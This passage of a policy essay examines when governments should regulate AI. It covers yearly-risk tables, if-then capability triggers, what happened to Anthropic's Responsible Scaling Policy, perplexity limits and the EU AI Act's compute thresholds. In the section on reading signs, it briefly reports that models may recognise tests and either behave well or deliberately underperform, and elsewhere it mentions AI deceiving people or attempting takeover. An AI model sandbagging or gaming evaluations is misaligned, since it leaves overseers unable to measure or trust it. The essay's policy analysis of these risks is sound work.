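Now suppose that if the danger turns out not to be real, the government can repeal the law after a year and lose only 1 unit. The expected loss from acting at once is then ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, which is better than waiting whenever *h* is above one-sixth. A law that expires unless legislators renew it is therefore much easier to justify early than a permanent one. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky 2024) similarly suggests that people who write safety rules for AI release early versions and improve them, as AI companies do with products.

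### A rate without a date

The example assumed that a law works as soon as the government passes it. Suppose instead that a law takes effect four years after the government starts work on it, and that dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year. If the government starts today, the chance that AI arrives before the law takes effect is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If it starts in five years, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

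Waiting could still make sense if the government would write a better law in five years. If a law is useful only when it is ready before AI arrives, the later law has to be about 1.29 times as good (0.95⁴/0.95⁹) to justify the wait. The table gives this factor for other rates.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Too late if work starts today | Too late if work starts in five years | How much better the later law must be |
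| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 8.6% | 5% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 37.0% | 29% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 61.3% | 69% |

To use this table, the government needs a rough estimate of the chance that dangerous AI arrives in a given year. It doesn't need to predict the year, since at 5% a year dangerous AI could arrive next year or in fifty years. The claim that dangerous AI will come eventually doesn't include such an estimate. At 0.1% a year, the government could sensibly wait for a slightly better law, but at 10% it almost certainly shouldn't.

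Forecasters who disagree about dates can still agree about what to do. The Forethought essay gives Ord's one-in-five chance within five years, which works out at about 4.4% a year, and Kokotajlo's 28% chance by January 2029, which is about 11% a year. To justify a five-year delay, a law would have to be 25% better on Ord's figure and almost 80% better on Kokotajlo's. Either forecast is a good reason to start soon, unless the government expects to learn a great deal from waiting.

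The table simplifies by assuming a constant yearly risk. If the risk is instead 1% a year for five years and 10% a year after that, a government that starts today still has a 3.9% chance of being late, but one that starts in five years has a 38% chance. A low risk this year is therefore a poor reason to delay slow work if the risk is likely to rise.

A government that isn't ready to pass a law can shorten the lead time by drafting the text, hiring inspectors and developing tests. If this work reduces the remaining lead time from four years to one, waiting five years leaves a 26% chance of being too late at the 5% rate, instead of 37%. The preparation costs much less than regulating the industry, and the government can still decide later whether to pass the law.

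### How a trigger uses an untimed claim

The option value of waiting comes from learning something before deciding. People who propose triggers try to specify in advance what evidence should prompt action. For example, the claim that AI will one day help terrorists build weapons has no date, but a government can use it to write a rule requiring developers to add certain safeguards once a model can give that help.

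Karnofsky's if-then commitments, in the Carnegie Endowment paper, require a fairly exact trigger. In his example, the trigger is a model that would give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he later proposed six capabilities that might deserve such preparation.

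Ideally, testers would give some novices the model and others only a search engine, then compare how many in each group built the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so testers use harmless substitute tasks in a laboratory or, more often, questions about biology and chemistry. Because answering these questions is easier than building a weapon, a model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

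A trigger works only if the time between the sign and the harm is at least as long as the response takes. If a sign appears two years before the harm and the response takes four years, the trigger fails whether the harm comes in 2028 or 2080. If the government has already done three years of the preparation, the same trigger leaves a year to spare. A trigger lets a government postpone the costly part of a policy, but the government still has to start the slow part early, and the case for starting early depends on a rate. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when tests show that a capability is near. The fire-alarm essay raised a different problem, that people might never agree on a sign.

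Some harms leave governments time to act after a warning sign appears. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner observes that the best AI models keep getting more expensive to train, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. When a leading company first builds a model that could help a novice attack a power grid, few people can use it without restrictions. Later, many people can run an equally capable model on their own computers. Toner calls the time between these events an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to stockpile protective equipment, monitor disease outbreaks and help power companies improve their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends adaptation, because controlling which systems exist becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

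Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies could delay the release of freely downloadable models, and researchers could get better at predicting which dangerous abilities are coming. The buffer may still be too short. Toner thinks a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good laptop only a couple of years later. With a two-year buffer, a four-year programme to protect hospitals would have to begin two years before any model had the dangerous ability.

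The approach also assumes that people would cause the harm. Toner is much less hopeful that it would work against an AI that tries to take over. Such a system could do harm inside the company that built it, before anyone else had a copy, so there might be no gap.

### What happened to Anthropic's trigger

The longest test of triggers so far comes from a company, Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain capability levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. GovAI credits such frameworks with laying a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

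The promise had some effect. Anthropic (2026) reports that the promise led staff to develop better filters for dangerous requests about weapons, and that the company began using its next level of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its promise to pause whether or not its competitors did, partly because the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish,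 so a regulator who relied on them would only have results for older models.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company had already removed a requirement for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level in 2024. Researchers couldn't yet predict with confidence how large the buffer should be, so Anthropic lacked good evidence on what determines whether a trigger comes early enough.

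Competition was the other main reason. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors can show they have contained the risk. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still choose to pause at other times.

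Anthropic put real safeguards in place in May 2025, so its commitments had some value. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders nonetheless think the company broke them, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. The promise worked when the response was manageable and Anthropic could carry it out alone, but not when responding might have meant losing its position in the industry. Karnofsky expected this difficulty in 2024, when he suggested that companies include escape clauses in case a less careful rival caught up. He also wrote that voluntary commitments wouldn't be enough in the long run.

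A government can bind every company in its territory and so remove part of the competitive problem. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would itself persuade governments to act, but says this didn't happen. In September 2026, leading technology companies signed an accord at the White House. They police themselves under it, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including outside audits, and says the White House was considering making them binding.

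*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive people or fakes good behaviour, and argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them, yet no pause has followed. The test is somewhat unfair because the triggers were chosen after the events, but it does show how easily people can get used to a warning sign when nobody has committed to a response.

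### Reading the sign in time

A trigger also fails if nobody can measure accurately whether it has been met. Models that recognise a test could behave well during it and avoid setting off a trigger for misbehaviour, or deliberately do badly and stay below a capability threshold. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* also describes the problem of models recognising tests.

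In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026) recommends tracking perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity may be harder to manipulate because researchers calculate it before the training that turns the model into an assistant, when the model is less likely to recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Companies would agree on a perplexity limit and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard.

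Judging by OpenAI's own perplexity figures, which it published with the proposal, a trigger could leave a regulator very little time to act. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects important new capabilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68 on this scale. A safety margin as wide as that range would have given a regulator 11 months at the old pace, but would give it less than seven weeks at the new one.

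The acceleration may be smaller than it looks, since OpenAI measured only 13 models on a small sample of its own code. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is. Sudden jumps can happen on other measures too. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes one by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend. A jump that large could take a developer straight past a buffer.

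Perplexity has its own weaknesses as a trigger. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it ignores the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress in between. Companies also split words into pieces differently, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) says this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a shared limit than they were.

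The most serious problem is that nobody knows which perplexity score corresponds to which danger. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what the next capabilities will be. The measure could show that AI is improving quickly, but a government would still need another argument that AI will reach the limit before it causes the harm.

Governments may not see the evidence at all. In October 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them to protect its secrets. Anthropic's trigger for this kind of acceleration was a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. In February the company had acknowledged that it was becoming harder to show that its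 models had not reached a related threshold in its old policy, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed publicly reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outside evaluators working inside the company would check the figures. These measures could give governments earlier warning if other companies published them too. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI companies can already change global security faster than states can design rules, so a trigger known only inside a company is of little use to a government.

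### The EU's dates and thresholds

The European Union's AI Act combines fixed dates with a trigger. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans on a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026, as BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. These dates give companies and regulators time to prepare, and aren't forecasts of when AI will become dangerous.

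The EU uses computing power as a trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Computing power is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, which is earlier than anyone can test the finished model.

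Training compute is also a rough guide to danger. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable of their time, used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and often considerably less. California's law SB 53 uses 10<sup>26</sup> to define a frontier model, so most of these models would fall below its threshold. The EU's lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> will cover more of them, but it too will miss more capable models as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> in just over two years. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can also add individual models that fall below it.

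The Act is good evidence for starting before the danger is clear. The Commission's 2021 proposal was wrong about which AI systems would matter most. It hardly dealt with general-purpose models, and lawmakers added most of the rules for them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They could do so because a bill was already going through the legislature. If the EU had started only when ChatGPT appeared and taken just as long, its enforcement powers would have begun in about March 2028, more than a year and a half later than under the Act's actual timetable.

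The fixed dates have also caused difficulties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. Under the proposal, the rules would apply a set time after the standards became available, or on a final deadline if that came first. Other triggers could also have a final deadline, which would protect the public if the trigger event never happened or officials kept arguing about whether it had.

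### Which policies need a forecast

The information a government needs depends on how soon the policy would take effect, how much it costs if the danger is far off, and whether adopting it at the wrong time can do harm.

| What the decision needs | Examples | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No forecast or trigger | Reporting serious accidents, screening orders for synthetic DNA | Useful even if the risk from advanced AI is negligible |
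| A rough yearly rate | Drafting a law, training inspectors, developing ways to verify a treaty | Slow to finish, and the cost of delay depends on the rate |
| A trigger | Holding back a model, tightening security around its weights | Costly if the danger is absent, but quick if the preparation is complete |
| A dated forecast | Restricting chip sales to a rival country | Can help if AI arrives soon and do harm if it arrives late |

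A single yearly rate isn't enough for Ord's example of the chip restrictions, because it might not distinguish a risk that peaks in three years from one that begins in ten.

Several rows of the table apply to a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. Even a rate of 1% a year could justify government work on inspection methods and a draft treaty, because that work is cheap and slow. Once the treaty was finished, governments could use a trigger to decide when to begin the halt. To decide whether the halt was worthwhile, they would also need to estimate how long safety research would take, and forecasters have spent far less effort on that question than on when advanced AI will arrive.
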